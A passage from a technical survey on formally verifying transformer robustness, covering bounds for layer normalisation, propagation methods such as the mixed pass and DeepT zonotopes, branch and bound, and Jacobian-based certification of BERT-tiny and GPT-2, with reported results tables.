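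How much such errors widen the final bounds depends on how the verifier tracks them through later blocks. Suppose each block adds −0.9x to its input x, with a relaxation error of up to 0.05. If every error keeps its own variable, later blocks shrink it along with x, and the half-width of the total error settles near 0.056. If the verifier instead turns the accumulated error into an interval after each block, every later addition multiplies the half-width by 1.9, and it reaches 34 after ten blocks. Keeping the variables gives tighter bounds but requires storing and multiplying more generators.

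Zhang, Huang and colleagues found that, in a small transformer, errors from normalisation and ReLU made up only about 6% of the uncertainty entering the second layer's attention but caused 49% of the width of the score differences, because multiplying queries by keys amplified them. Giving each error its own variable before the multiplication lets some of the error terms cancel. Together with other improvements, this raised the share of attention patterns certified in the second layer from 25% to 80% in a model with 8 coordinates per token, and from 4.2% to 75% in one with 16.

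### Normalisation step by step

LayerNorm, the usual normalisation in older transformers, takes a vector x with d coordinates and computes

μ = (1/d) Σᵢ xᵢ,
σ = √( (1/d) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)² + c ),
zᵢ = (xᵢ − μ)/σ,
yᵢ = γᵢzᵢ + βᵢ.

The scales γᵢ and shifts βᵢ are learned during training, and the small constant c, typically 10⁻⁵, prevents division by zero. RMSNorm does not subtract the mean μ and divides each xᵢ by the square root of the mean square.

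Subtracting the mean is affine, so linear bounds and zonotopes handle it exactly. Shi and colleagues relax the other steps one at a time:

- **Square:** a chord above and a tangent below, as for the exponentials in softmax.
- **Mean of the squares:** this is affine again.
- **Square root:** it curves downward, so a tangent lies above it and a chord below.
- **Division:** as in softmax, they bound the reciprocal 1/σ first and then the product (xᵢ − μ) · (1/σ).

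A plane that lies below a quotient at all four corners of a rectangle can still rise above it along an edge. Checking the corners therefore doesn't prove that the plane is a lower bound, so the quotient is not bounded directly.

Most of the difficulty comes from squaring xᵢ − μ. The lower bound on the square must not be negative, because the next step takes a square root. If xᵢ − μ can be either negative or positive, the only tangent that never goes negative over its range is the flat one at zero, so the lower bound on the square is 0.

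The vector x = (3, 1, −1, −3) has mean 0 and variance 5, so its first normalised coordinate is z₁ = 3/√5 ≈ 1.34. If each coordinate of x varies by up to r, then x₁ − μ, where μ is the mean, varies by up to 1.5r. The table uses this exact range for each centred coordinate and plain intervals for the remaining steps.

| r | Interval for the variance | Bounds on z₁ | True range of z₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
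| 0.5 | [2.56, 8.56] | [0.77, 2.34] | [1.09, 1.53] |
| 1 | [1.13, 13.25] | [0.41, 4.24] | [0.82, 1.65] |
| 1.5 | [0.28, 19.06] | [0.17, 9.90] | [0.51, 1.71] |
| 2 | [0, 26] | [0, 1,897] | [0, 1.73] |

At r = 2, the ranges of all four centred coordinates include zero. The lower bound on the variance is therefore 0, the lower bound on σ is √c ≈ 0.003, and the upper bound on the quotient is about 6/0.003. No input produces a quotient near this size, because x₁ is at least 1 and x₄ is at most −1, so the true variance is at least 0.5. The verifier's lower bound is 0 because it bounds each square separately, which allows all four centred coordinates to be zero at once. That could happen only if all four coordinates were equal.

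Treating LayerNorm as a single function avoids much of this looseness. Zhang, Huang and colleagues use its derivative,

(γ/σ)(I − 11ᵀ/d − zzᵀ/d),

where I is the identity matrix, 1 is a vector of ones, and γ multiplies row by row. The two subtracted terms are there because LayerNorm ignores a shift of all coordinates by the same amount and, apart from the effect of c, a rescaling of the centred vector. In the example with r = 0.5, the derivative predicts 1.34 ± 0.22 for z₁. That is close to the true range and less than a third as wide as the step-by-step bound. A sound bound must also cover the error of this linear approximation, which grows with the square of the perturbation and with 1/σ³. So a small variance causes trouble here too.

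RMSNorm is somewhat easier. For the same vector with r = 2, the mean square lies in [0.5, 17]. This interval is exact, because each square involves a different coordinate. Dividing step by step still puts z₁ as high as 7.1, since x₁ appears in both the numerator and the denominator. For positive x₁, we can avoid the repetition by writing (and leaving out c)

z₁ = √d / √(1 + (x₂² + … + x_d²)/x₁²).

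Plain intervals then give [0.30, 1.96], the exact range over the box.

### The cap on normalised vectors

Normalisation also limits how large its output can be, whatever the input. The zᵢ sum to zero, and their squares sum to at most d (exactly d if c = 0). Pick one coordinate z_k. The other d − 1 coordinates sum to −z_k, and their squares sum to at most d − z_k². The square of a sum of d − 1 numbers is at most d − 1 times the sum of their squares, so

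z_k² ≤ (d − 1)(d − z_k²), which gives |z_k| ≤ √(d − 1).

After LayerNorm's scaling and shifting, each output coordinate satisfies |y_k − β_k| ≤ |γ_k|√(d − 1). For RMSNorm, the normalised coordinates need not sum to zero, so √d replaces √(d − 1) in the bound.

In the example, the cap is √3 ≈ 1.73. It replaces the bound of 1,897 and equals the largest value z₁ can take at r = 2.

Separate caps on each coordinate are much less informative when there are hundreds of coordinates. GPT-2 small has 768, so the cap on each zᵢ is 27.7, whereas their root-mean-square size is about 1. One coordinate can reach 27.7 only if all the others equal −0.036, but the separate caps allow vectors in which every coordinate is 27.7.

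The sum of squares gives a tighter shape. Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, describe it as an ellipsoid. If c = 0 and no γ_k is zero, every output satisfies

Σₖ ((y_k − β_k)/γ_k)² = d.

Suppose the next layer computes a weighted sum of the z_k with weights w_k. The sum can reach √(d − 1) · Σ|w_k| over the box of caps, but it can't exceed √d · √(Σw_k²) on the ellipsoid. With 768 weights of size 0.1 and mixed signs, the first bound is about 2,127 and the second is 76.8. A verifier can therefore get a much tighter bound on the next affine layer by computing it directly from the ellipsoid instead of first reducing the ellipsoid to intervals.

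Whether either cap proves anything useful depends on the property. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) trained transformers to predict a polynomial's values from examples in the prompt. When the true values grew beyond the training range, the predictions levelled off at fixed limits. They proved that a final normalisation followed by a continuous readout keeps the prediction within some fixed bound for every input. Such a cap could be enough on its own to prove a property like "the prediction never exceeds 100".

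The ellipsoid bound is almost always vacuous for a margin, the difference between two logits. This difference is a weighted sum of the y_k, so over the whole ellipsoid it varies equally far above and below its value at y = β. Its minimum is positive only if the shift β favours the first token so strongly that the first token's logit is higher on every input. To prove anything about a particular prompt, a verifier needs bounds that depend on that prompt.

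### Relax it, remove it or add constraints

Relaxing the full operation leaves the model unchanged. *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, a 2026 paper by Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, does this for a small transformer whose softmax and LayerNorm an exact solver could not encode. The paper uses bound propagation to try to prove that switching off part of the network removes one skill and preserves another over a whole region of embeddings. The proofs covered about nine times as many perturbed input dimensions as the exact solver could handle, although that solver worked on simpler networks.

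Shi and colleagues instead changed the model. They dropped the division by σ, so that normalisation became y = γ(x − μ) + β, which is affine, and trained the network in this form. The table gives their results for Yelp reviews when one word's embedding can move within an l2 ball. The second-last column gives the distance to the nearest word that changes the answer when substituted, which is an upper limit on any certified radius.

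| Layers | Normalisation | Accuracy | Certified radius | Nearest word that changes the answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard | 91.7% | 0.019 | 15.4 | 0.13% |
| 1 | No division | 91.5% | 0.483 | 1.0 | 48% |
| 1 | None | 91.4% | 0.447 | 0.9 | 49% |
| 2 | Standard | 92.0% | 0.002 | 15.5 | 0.016% |
| 2 | No division | 91.5% | 0.149 | 1.1 | 14% |
| 2 | None | 91.5% | 0.154 | 1.0 | 15% |

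Dropping the division raised the one-layer certified radius 25-fold and hardly affected accuracy. But the distance to the nearest harmful word also fell from 15.4 to 1.0, so distances in the two models are not directly comparable. One likely reason is that the standard model normalises embeddings right after looking them up, so their overall scale hardly affects its answers. As a share of the distance to the nearest harmful word, the certified radius grew even more, from 0.13% to 48%.

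Removing normalisation worked about as well as simplifying it, so the benefit comes from avoiding the division. The change had little downside for these small classifiers. It cannot be used to verify an existing model, because a proof about the retrained network does not apply to the original. The simplified operation also does not limit the size of its output.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues keep the operation and add known properties of its output as constraints. They tested these constraints, together with the constraint that attention weights sum to one, on a small two-layer transformer. The table gives the average width of the output bounds for four perturbation radii.

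| Constraints | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 11.5 | 196.7 | 4,481 |
| LayerNorm only | 1.10 | 7.3 | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| Attention weights only | 0.70 | 3.6 | 32.2 | 656 |
| Both | 0.70 | 4.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 |

The LayerNorm constraint makes no difference at the smallest radius, but at the largest it reduces the width from 4,481 to 8.3. With the LayerNorm constraint alone, the width barely changes as the radius grows fivefold from 0.02 to 0.1. LayerNorm's cap on each of the 8 coordinates already limits the width to 5.3 times the scale γ, so these bounds probably reflect the cap more than the perturbation. At 0.02, using both constraints gave a wider bound than using the attention constraint alone. Intersecting the two results would have avoided this.

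The same plateau is clearer in a larger model with 128 coordinates. With both constraints, the width was 233.1 at radius 0.01 and 234.3 at radius 0.1, about a fifth of the 1,141.6 that plain intervals gave at every radius. Although the constrained bound is much narrower, it barely changes when the perturbation grows tenfold, so it has lost nearly all information about the input set.

### Normalising before or after the block

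Early transformers used Post-LN, which normalises after each residual addition by computing LN(x + f(x)), where f is the attention or feed-forward layer. The cap then applies to the residual stream itself, so after each normalisation the interval for coordinate k is at most 2|γ_k|√(d − 1) wide. Widths inside the attention and feed-forward layers have no such limit. However, the skip connection also passes through the normalisation, so each block adds relaxation error to a path that would otherwise be exact.

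Pre-LN, which later became standard, computes x + f(LN(x)). The skip path is a plain sum from the first block to the last, so linear bounds and zonotopes add no error on it. But normalisation no longer bounds the residual stream. Naim and colleagues write out the recursion to show that the stream's final value is the embedded input plus the outputs of all the blocks, so a large component of the input can pass straight through. For trained Pre-LN models, Kan and colleagues derive an upper bound on the size of the residual stream that grows exponentially with depth. Growth of this kind had already appeared in earlier experiments.

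How loose the bounds are after the next normalisation depends on their width relative to σ, because normalisation divides by σ and its derivative shrinks as σ grows. If a vector and its uncertainty both double, the normalised result is almost unchanged. Pre-LN also limits what each block can add, because f has fixed weights and receives a bounded input. A verifier that uses this limit gets intervals that grow by at most a fixed amount per addition, instead of being multiplied each time.

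Some newer models, including Gemma 3, normalise both the input and the output of each layer f, which is known as Peri-LN. Each addition then changes coordinate k by at most |γ_k|√(d − 1) + |β_k|, which depends only on the number of coordinates d and the output normalisation's trained scale γ and shift β. With 768 coordinates, scales of 1 and no shift, the 24 additions in a 12-block model contribute at most 665. A bound that instead grew by a factor of 1.9 at each addition would end up about 4.9 million times larger than it started. Kan and colleagues likewise prove that the average size of the residual stream grows at most linearly with depth. A limit of 665 is still far too loose to prove a margin, so it is useful only when tighter bounds fail.

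The placement of normalisation also affects the first attention layer. With Post-LN, the layer's queries and keys are affine functions of the perturbed vectors, so the exact products described earlier apply directly. Pre-LN normalises the vectors first, which adds error, although the added error was small in GPT-2's first layer. Post-LN has this advantage only in the first layer, because scores in later layers depend on vectors that the first block has already normalised.

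## Carrying bounds through many layers and long inputs

Once a verifier has a bound for every operation in a block, it must chain these bounds through all the layers. The order of the steps determines how long this takes and how tight the final bounds are.

Ordinary feed-forward networks show the basic trade-off between precision and computation. For L layers with N neurons each, *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network*, a presentation on DeepPoly, gives about LN² operations for intervals and L²N³ for DeepPoly's backward pass. Intervals need one matrix-vector product per layer. The backward pass tracks N expressions at once, so each layer it crosses requires a product of two N-by-N matrices. It also starts again from every layer, which adds the second factor of L. In a transformer, N is the number of tokens times the vector length, so a 32-token sentence with vectors of length 256 has N = 8,192.

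### One changed token reaches every position

If only the embedding of token r varies, then only that token's query, key and value are uncertain in the first attention layer. The score sᵢⱼ is uncertain only if i or j is r, so 2n − 1 of the n² scores are uncertain. With 128 tokens, that is 255 out of 16,384. All but one of these are products of an uncertain vector and a fixed one, so they are exact linear functions of the embedding. Only sᵣᵣ, the token's score with itself, needs the product planes described earlier.

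Uncertainty about token r spreads to every position within the first layer. Every row of scores contains one score with token r, and softmax divides by the sum over the whole row, so all the attention weights become uncertain. Each position's result also includes a share of token r's uncertain value. From the second layer on, all 16,384 scores are therefore dot products of two uncertain vectors and need a relaxation, compared with only one score in the first layer.

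Letting a second token vary raises the first-layer count from 1 to 4 and leaves the later counts unchanged. In models that generate text, the positions before r stay exact because they cannot attend to it. A change to the last token of a prompt therefore affects only that position in every layer, while a change to the first token reaches every position.

### Forward, backward and mixed passes

Shi and colleagues divide a transformer into m sub-layers, each of which performs one operation at all n positions. A backward pass must record how each position in one sub-layer depends on each position in an earlier one. This takes a coefficient matrix for every pair of sub-layers and every pair of positions, so the number of matrices is on the order of m²n². With 30 sub-layers and 128 tokens, m²n² is about 14.7 million, and with vectors of length 256, each matrix has 65,536 entries.

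Their method avoids this with a forward pass inside attention. Each query, key and value has a lower and an upper linear function of the perturbed embeddings. The verifier substitutes these functions into the planes for the scores, then carries the result through the exponentials, the division and the weighted sum. This gives two linear functions for each coordinate of the attention output. They contain only the perturbed embeddings because all the others are constants. If few tokens vary, the forward pass therefore needs only about mn matrices.

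Everything outside attention still uses the backward pass, which produces tighter bounds. The verifier starts from a later sub-layer, works back to the nearest attention output, and substitutes the stored functions to get bounds in terms of the input. Because the backward pass never crosses attention, each position depends only on itself, and the number of matrices falls to m²n. In the example, that is 115,200 instead of 14.7 million.

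The saving is smaller if many tokens vary. When all n tokens vary, each stored function covers n embeddings, and the forward part needs as much memory as mn² matrices. The shortcut also loses some precision because the stored functions bound each attention output separately, whereas a full backward pass can cancel terms that two outputs share.

Shi and colleagues measured both effects on small models with a quarter of their usual width. They varied one word's embedding and measured the change in l2 distance. Times are in seconds.

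| Order | Yelp radius | Yelp time | SST radius | SST time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 0.599 | 12.4 | 0.366 | 12.6 |
| Backward only | 0.947 | 140.4 | 0.439 | 178.8 |
| Mixed | 0.946 | 26.0 | 0.439 | 24.3 |

The mixed pass was five to seven times as fast as the backward pass and gave radii almost as large. The forward pass took half as long as the mixed pass, but its radii were 37% smaller on Yelp and 17% smaller on SST. The radii in this test are at least about as large as those of the one-layer models in the paper's main experiment, so these models were probably very shallow. The similar radii from the mixed and backward passes are therefore weak evidence about networks with six or twelve layers, where the verifier takes the shortcut many times.

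### The first certified radii

Shi and colleagues ran their main experiment on classifiers with one to three layers, four attention heads, vectors of length 256 and the simplified normalisation from the previous section. They trained these classifiers from scratch on Yelp and SST. They left out pretrained models such as BERT, which they considered too hard to bound tightly at the time.

For each setting, they took ten correctly classified test sentences of at most 32 tokens when one word varied and at most 16 when two did. They found the largest certified radius for every choice of positions and averaged the results. When one word varied, the upper limit is again the distance to the nearest word that changes the answer. They found that word by trying the whole vocabulary. The table shows averages for l2 distance.

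| Data and layers | Intervals, one word | Mixed pass, one word | Upper limit, one word | Mixed pass as share of limit | Mixed pass, two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% | 0.290 |
| Yelp, 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% | 0.078 |
| Yelp, 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 | 7% | 0.035 |
| SST, 1 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.454 | 0.658 | 69% | 0.229 |
| SST, 2 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.315 | 0.628 | 50% | 0.149 |
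| SST, 3 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.173 | 0.590 | 29% | 0.083 |

The upper limit hardly changes with depth, so the certified radius probably shrinks mostly because the bounds get looser, not because the models get more fragile. The radius fell by roughly half when a second word was allowed to vary, although the sentences in that test were shorter.

The input radius that interval bounds can certify shrinks by a factor of 300 to 1,400 with each added layer. At three layers, a certified radius of 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ means almost nothing in practice, because neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 0.1 are about 7 × 10⁻⁹ apart and a coordinate of that size has no other value within the radius.

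Intervals also gave the same radius for l1, l2 and l∞ distance (l∞ is the largest change in any one coordinate), because the smallest box around a ball of radius ε is the same for all three. Linear bounds use the ball's shape, and they came closest to the upper limit for l2. On three-layer Yelp models, their certified radius was 7% of the upper limit for l2, 3% for l∞ and 2% for l1.

Even loose radii can show which words matter. Shi and colleagues used a one-layer model to rank the words in 100 SST sentences by certified radius divided by the length of the word's embedding, treating words with smaller values as more important. They compared the ranking with human ratings of how positive or negative each word is, from 0 (neutral) to 2 (most extreme). The words ranked most important had an average rating of 0.57, and those ranked least important 0.01. A ranking by gradients gave 0.47 and 0.40.

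### Greater depth, longer sentences and more changed words

Zhang, Shen and colleagues, who developed GaLileo, also ran the mixed pass on deeper models. On SST, with vectors of length 128 and one word varying in l2 distance, the average certified radius fell from 0.328 at three layers to 0.083 at six and 0.0037 at twelve. The time per word rose from 5.9 to 15.9 and then 53.8 seconds. Twelve layers took 9 times as long as three, less than the factor of 16 that m² would suggest, but the radius shrank 89-fold, so at these sizes the loss of precision limits the method long before computing time does.

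Sentence length mattered less. On three-layer Yelp models, the average radius was 0.134 for sentences of 9 to 16 tokens and 0.157 for sentences of 25 to 32, with nearly the same running time. On six-layer models, the longer sentences had about twice the radius of the shorter ones, possibly because each word in a longer sentence has less influence on the answer.

These results do not extend to long documents. Even the mixed pass needs a linear function for each of the n² scores. With 4,096 tokens and one varying embedding of length 256, the lower functions for a single attention head contain 4.3 billion coefficients, or 17 GB in 32-bit arithmetic. Processing the rows in batches reduces peak memory, but the verifier still has to compute every coefficient. The earlier results on long softmax rows suggest that the bounds would also be loose.

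Zhang, Shen and colleagues published results for larger numbers of changed words only for GaLileo. Its softmax formula, as printed, is not always sound, so the reported radii may not be valid certificates, but the trend is still useful. On three-layer SST models, the average l2 radius fell from 0.149 with two changed words to 0.047 with five, while the time rose only from 6.1 to 7.4 seconds. The changed words were the ones with the smallest individual radii in each sentence, which an attacker would also choose.

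Depth appears to loosen the bounds more when the whole input varies. In GaLileo's tests on transformers that classify MNIST digits, going from two layers to three reduced the l2 radius 22-fold, from 0.0037 to 0.00017, and with four layers it was 0.000029.

### DeepT's zonotopes

A zonotope also moves forward through the network, but it keeps the shared variables that a forward pass with linear bounds loses when it computes lower and upper functions separately. The main new idea in DeepT, by Bonaert and colleagues, is the multi-norm zonotope. The variables of an ordinary zonotope range independently, so it has to enclose an l2 ball in a box. DeepT adds a second group of variables with a joint limit:

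x = c + Aφ + Bε, with ‖φ‖ₚ ≤ 1 and each εⱼ between −1 and 1.

Here φ describes the input ball, measured in lp distance, and ε holds the relaxation errors. If Aₖ and Bₖ are the rows for coordinate k, the largest value of that coordinate is

cₖ + ‖Aₖ‖_q + ‖Bₖ‖₁, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Suppose Aₖ has 256 entries of size 0.1. Then φ contributes at most 0.1 × √256 = 1.6 if it lies in an l2 ball, 25.6 if it lies in a box, and 0.1 if it lies in an l1 ball.

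To multiply a query by a key, DeepT expands the product of the two expressions. The constant and linear terms are exact. DeepT encloses the remaining sum of products of variables in an interval, which it represents by shifting the centre and adding one new ε. In the earlier example with q = 2 + t and k = t, the linear part is 2t and the remainder is t².

DeepT has a fast and a precise variant, which bound this remainder differently. The fast variant bounds the two factors in each coordinate separately, so it puts t² in [−1, 1] and the product in [−3, 3]. The precise variant first collects the coefficient of every pair εᵢεⱼ and uses the fact that squares are never negative, so it puts t² in [0, 1] and the product in [−2, 3]. The product's true range is [−1, 3]. Collecting the pairs also lets terms from different coordinates cancel, but it takes more computation, because 1,000 generators form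 about half a million pairs for every score. The fast variant's computation grows only linearly with the number of generators.

DeepT bounds softmax using the rewritten weight and the sum-to-one constraint from the section on softmax. The exponential and the reciprocal each need an upper and a lower line. In a zonotope these lines must be parallel, because a zonotope has one linear part plus an error of fixed size. Linear bounds can have two different slopes, so they can be tighter for a single operation.

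The new variables for relaxation errors soon take up a lot of memory. One attention head with 128 tokens has 16,384 scores, each of which can add a generator. If residual stream vectors have length 256, storing these generators at all positions takes 2.1 GB, and the rest of the block adds more.

DeepT therefore merges small generators as it moves through the stack. Enclosing a zonotope in a simpler one with fewer generators is an established technique, which *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) calls order reduction. Take

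x₁ = ε₁ + 0.1ε₂ + 0.1ε₃ + 0.1ε₄ and x₂ = ε₁ − 0.1ε₂ + 0.1ε₃ + 0.1ε₄.

Keeping ε₁ and replacing the rest with a box gives x₁ = ε₁ + 0.3ε₅ and x₂ = ε₁ + 0.3ε₆. Both coordinates keep their exact ranges, but the bound on x₁ − x₂ widens from ±0.2 to ±0.6 because the box does not preserve the dependence between the small terms. The user chooses how many generators to keep, and keeping more gives more precise bounds but uses more memory. The φ variables need no reduction because their number never grows.

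### DeepT compared with linear bounds

Bonaert and colleagues report average certified radii 28 times as large as those of the previous best method. They also certify long sentences in which every word can change to any of its synonyms. Running the model on every variant would take 100 to 1,000 times as long as certifying them.

The advantage over the mixed pass depends strongly on depth. The results below come from two separate experiments by Zhang, Shen and colleagues, both on Yelp models with vectors of length 128 and l2 distance. Times are in seconds.

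| Layers | Mixed pass, radius | Mixed pass, time | DeepT, radius | DeepT, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.137 | 5.6 | 0.194 | 24.1 |
| 6 | 0.0056 | 26.8 | 0.088 | 48.4 |
| 12 | not reported | not reported | 0.025 | 112.4 |

DeepT's radius was 1.4 times as large at three layers and 16 times as large at six. DeepT took about four times as long at three layers and less than twice as long at six.

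Huang, Wei and colleagues appear to conclude the opposite, writing in their review of earlier work that DeepT is notably more efficient than backward propagation but does not give better verification results. They cite Shi and colleagues for the backward method and describe a version that carries every bound back to the input one layer at a time. If they mean a full backward pass, both conclusions can be right. DeepT would then be tighter but slower than the mixed pass, and faster but no tighter than the full backward pass.

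This also fits how the methods work. The full backward pass can set each relaxation according to its effect on the final margin, which a forward method cannot do. DeepT keeps the links between positions that the mixed pass discards at every attention layer, which matters more in deeper networks. The tuned product planes of Liu, Zhang and Zhao would reduce DeepT's advantage, since their gains also grow with depth.

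### Choosing a propagation method

The right method depends mainly on how many layers the model has and how many tokens can change. The steps below start with the quickest options.

1. Count the allowed texts. If one word has eight synonyms, nine ordinary runs give an exact answer. If ten words have eight synonyms each, there are about 3.5 billion variants, and propagation becomes worthwhile.

2. Run intervals once, since they take so little time. They rarely prove anything about a model that nobody trained for them, but later steps can use their ranges wherever these happen to be tighter.

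3. For up to about three layers with one or two changed tokens, use the mixed pass. If the input is short and memory allows, also try a full backward pass, which gives up none of the cancellation across attention. A compromise is to take the ranges for the relaxations from a cheaper method and run a single backward pass from the margin.

4. For six or more layers, use DeepT's fast variant. eth-sri's *DeepT*, the code published with the paper, needs a graphics card with 11 GB of memory for the experiments that use only the fast variant and the mixed pass, and 24 GB to reproduce everything. The precise variant is worth trying if the model is small or the fast one narrowly fails. If memory runs out, keep fewer generators before shrinking the input set.

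5. For long inputs, estimate the memory for the n² scores before starting. Process the rows in batches if the scores do not fit. In a model that generates text, skip all positions before the first changed token, because ordinary arithmetic gives their values.

6. If the proof fails, search for the largest radius that the method can certify and compare it with the target. Tuned product planes may close a gap of a factor of two or three. A gap of 100 calls for another propagation method or another model.

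Very small models allow exact analysis instead. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) replaced softmax with sparsemax, a piecewise linear function whose weights also sum to one, and gave the whole network to an optimisation solver. It applied this method to lane departure warning for cars. Interval bounds still helped, because narrower ranges left the solver fewer cases to check.

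A more detailed set format can still fail in deep models. Zhang, Huang and colleagues passed their constrained polynomial zonotopes through a four-layer synthetic transformer one layer at a time, and the method failed in every test beyond the first layer. Using a linear approximation of the earlier layers restored the results, but they estimated the approximation's error from 30 sampled points.

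## Reaching pretrained models with search, linearisation or changed architectures

When the bounds from a single pass are too loose for a proof, a verifier can split the problem into smaller pieces and bound each one. It can also replace most of the network with its derivative and bound the error. If neither works, developers can build a model that is easier to verify.

### Branch and bound

Halving the input set tightened the linear bound on the small ReLU network in the first section. A transformer's input can have thousands of coordinates, so halving the range of one usually changes little. Modern verifiers therefore split the range of a value inside the network, a technique known as branch and bound. GenBaB, introduced in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024), extends the technique from ReLU networks to products,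 quotients, exponentials and other operations that transformers use.

GenBaB first computes ordinary linear bounds. If they fail to prove the property, it picks an internal value z with range [l, u] and a split point p, then creates two subproblems, one with z in [l, p] and the other with z in [p, u]. Every input belongs to at least one subproblem, so proving the property for both proves it for all inputs. The narrower ranges allow tighter relaxations. GenBaB drops a subproblem once its lower bound on the margin is positive and keeps splitting the others until none remain or time runs out.

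Splitting a ReLU's input at zero removes its relaxation error, because the function is linear on each side. A product stays nonlinear after a split, but the planes that bound it get tighter. In the earlier example, with q = 2 + t and k = t for t in [−1, 1], the true minimum of qk − 2t is 0, and the best mix of planes gave −1. If we split k at 0 and leave the range of q alone, the best mix gives −1/3 on both halves. If we also update the range of q, to [1, 2] on one half and [2, 3] on the other, the bound is exactly 0. GenBaB skips such updates to save time and narrows only the range it has split.

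For softmax, GenBaB can split the range of a score, which is the input to an exponential. If the score lies in [−1, 1], the chord lies up to 0.56 above the exponential. After a split at 0, the largest gap is 0.21 on the upper half and 0.08 on the lower half. Because these gaps are unequal, the midpoint isn't the best place to split, so GenBaB looks for the point that leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower lines. It computes these points in advance for many possible ranges and stores them in a table. Building the table took about 12 minutes for a vision transformer and is needed only once per model.

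Choosing which value to split is harder, because bounding the whole network again for every candidate would take too long. To estimate the effect of a split, GenBaB recomputes only the relaxations that directly follow the candidate, then uses linear functions saved from the first pass to carry the bound directly to the input. A poor estimate slows the search but cannot make the proof unsound.

Shi, Jin and colleagues tested this on small vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. They used small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset and let each pixel change by up to 1/255 of its range. The models had been trained on attacked images (adversarial training), because verification would otherwise have needed a much smaller limit on pixel changes. The researchers excluded images that plain CROWN could already certify and images on which an attack succeeded, and allowed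 300 seconds for each remaining image.

| Model | Images | DeepT | Tuned linear bounds | Splitting only ReLUs | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

Splitting raised the number of certified images from 22 to 242 out of 300. Splitting only the ReLUs in the feed-forward layers certified 235, so also splitting products, exponentials and quotients added just seven. Splitting operations other than ReLU matters more for BERT and GPT-2, which use GELU and have no ReLUs to split. On feed-forward networks with GELU, GenBaB raised the number certified from 44 to 82 with 100 units per layer, and from 27 to 39 with 500.

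Search works best when the initial bounds are almost tight enough. On two image networks not trained for robustness, GenBaB certified no more images than tuned bounds alone, probably because the initial bounds were too loose. Twenty successive splits can produce about a million subproblems, each needing its own bounds. In small attention experiments by Rezazadeh and Davoodi, branch and bound took 268 to 395 seconds per trial, while their single-pass method, Vertex-CROWN, took under 0.1 seconds. Applying the search to an ordinary pretrained language model would therefore require much better initial bounds.

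### Replacing earlier layers with their derivative

Zhang, Huang and colleagues went further with pretrained models by avoiding layer-by-layer propagation. They use the constrained polynomial zonotopes described earlier, which allow equations between the shared variables. For example, take the attention weights

a₁ = 0.5 + 0.2α₁ + 0.1α₁α₂ and a₂ = 0.5 − 0.2α₁ + 0.1α₃.

They sum to one only if α₃ = −α₁α₂. The verifier can add this equation to the set. The equation stays valid in later layers because affine maps, additions and multiplications change the coefficients but not the variables.

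Passing these sets through one layer after another quickly made them too loose. The alternative, called a recursive Jacobian connector, treats all the layers before the one of interest as a single function f and linearises it once at the original input x₀. (The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input.) If each input coordinate can vary by ε, the vector at token t becomes

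f_t(x₀) + Σⱼ αⱼ εJ_t⁽ʲ⁾ + α_t r_t,

where J_t⁽ʲ⁾ is the derivative with respect to input coordinate j, and each variable α lies between −1 and 1. The remainder r_t is meant to cover the error of the linear approximation. For the function x² near 1 with ε = 0.1, the linear part is 1 + 0.2α and the error is at most 0.01.

The method keeps only the largest derivative columns and moves the others into the remainder to save memory. The number of generators then doesn't depend on how many layers f contains. All tokens share the variables αⱼ, so terms can cancel when the next attention layer multiplies queries by keys. On BERT-tiny's second layer, the method certified 92.5% of attention patterns, compared with 43.8% for a box built from the same information.

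The table gives the main results beyond the first layer. In the attention rows, the property tested is whether each position keeps its most-attended token. In the other rows, it is whether the model's answer stays the same. The attention tests used eight-token inputs in which every token could vary. "Survived attack" is the share for which sampling and gradient attacks found no counterexample.

| Model and property | Radius | Certified | Survived attack | CROWN | Intervals |
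|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, second-layer attention | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 51.2% | 3.8% |
| BERT-tiny, sentiment label | 0.002 | 95.0% | 98.0% | not run | not run |
| GPT-2 small, second-layer attention | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 0.2% | 26.9% |
| GPT-2 small, third-layer attention | 0.001 | 27.1% | 62.5% | 4.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2 small, next token | 0.002 | 40.0% | 90.0% | not run | not run |
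| GPT-2 medium, second-layer attention | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 0.8% | 10.7% |

Certifying BERT-tiny's label took 0.7 seconds per sentence, while the GPT-2 medium computation took about 2,700 seconds per sample. The GPT-2 result covers only three samples and the second of the model's 24 layers, so it doesn't establish anything about the model's output. The method kept 128 of 8,192 derivative columns, which probably explains much of the gap between the 41.1% certified and the 90.9% that survived attack. Doubling the radius reduced the certified share to 13.5%, although 83.1% still survived attack.

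Computing derivatives for all 50,257 of GPT-2 small's next-token logits would take too long, so the method computes them only for the 20 most probable tokens. For the rest, it uses a cruder estimate based on how far the model's final vector can move. At radius 0.001, the check on all tokens succeeded for 92% of prompts. At radius 0.002, the check on the top 20 alone succeeded for 90%, so the cruder estimate caused most of the failures at that radius.

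### Two heads with the same label

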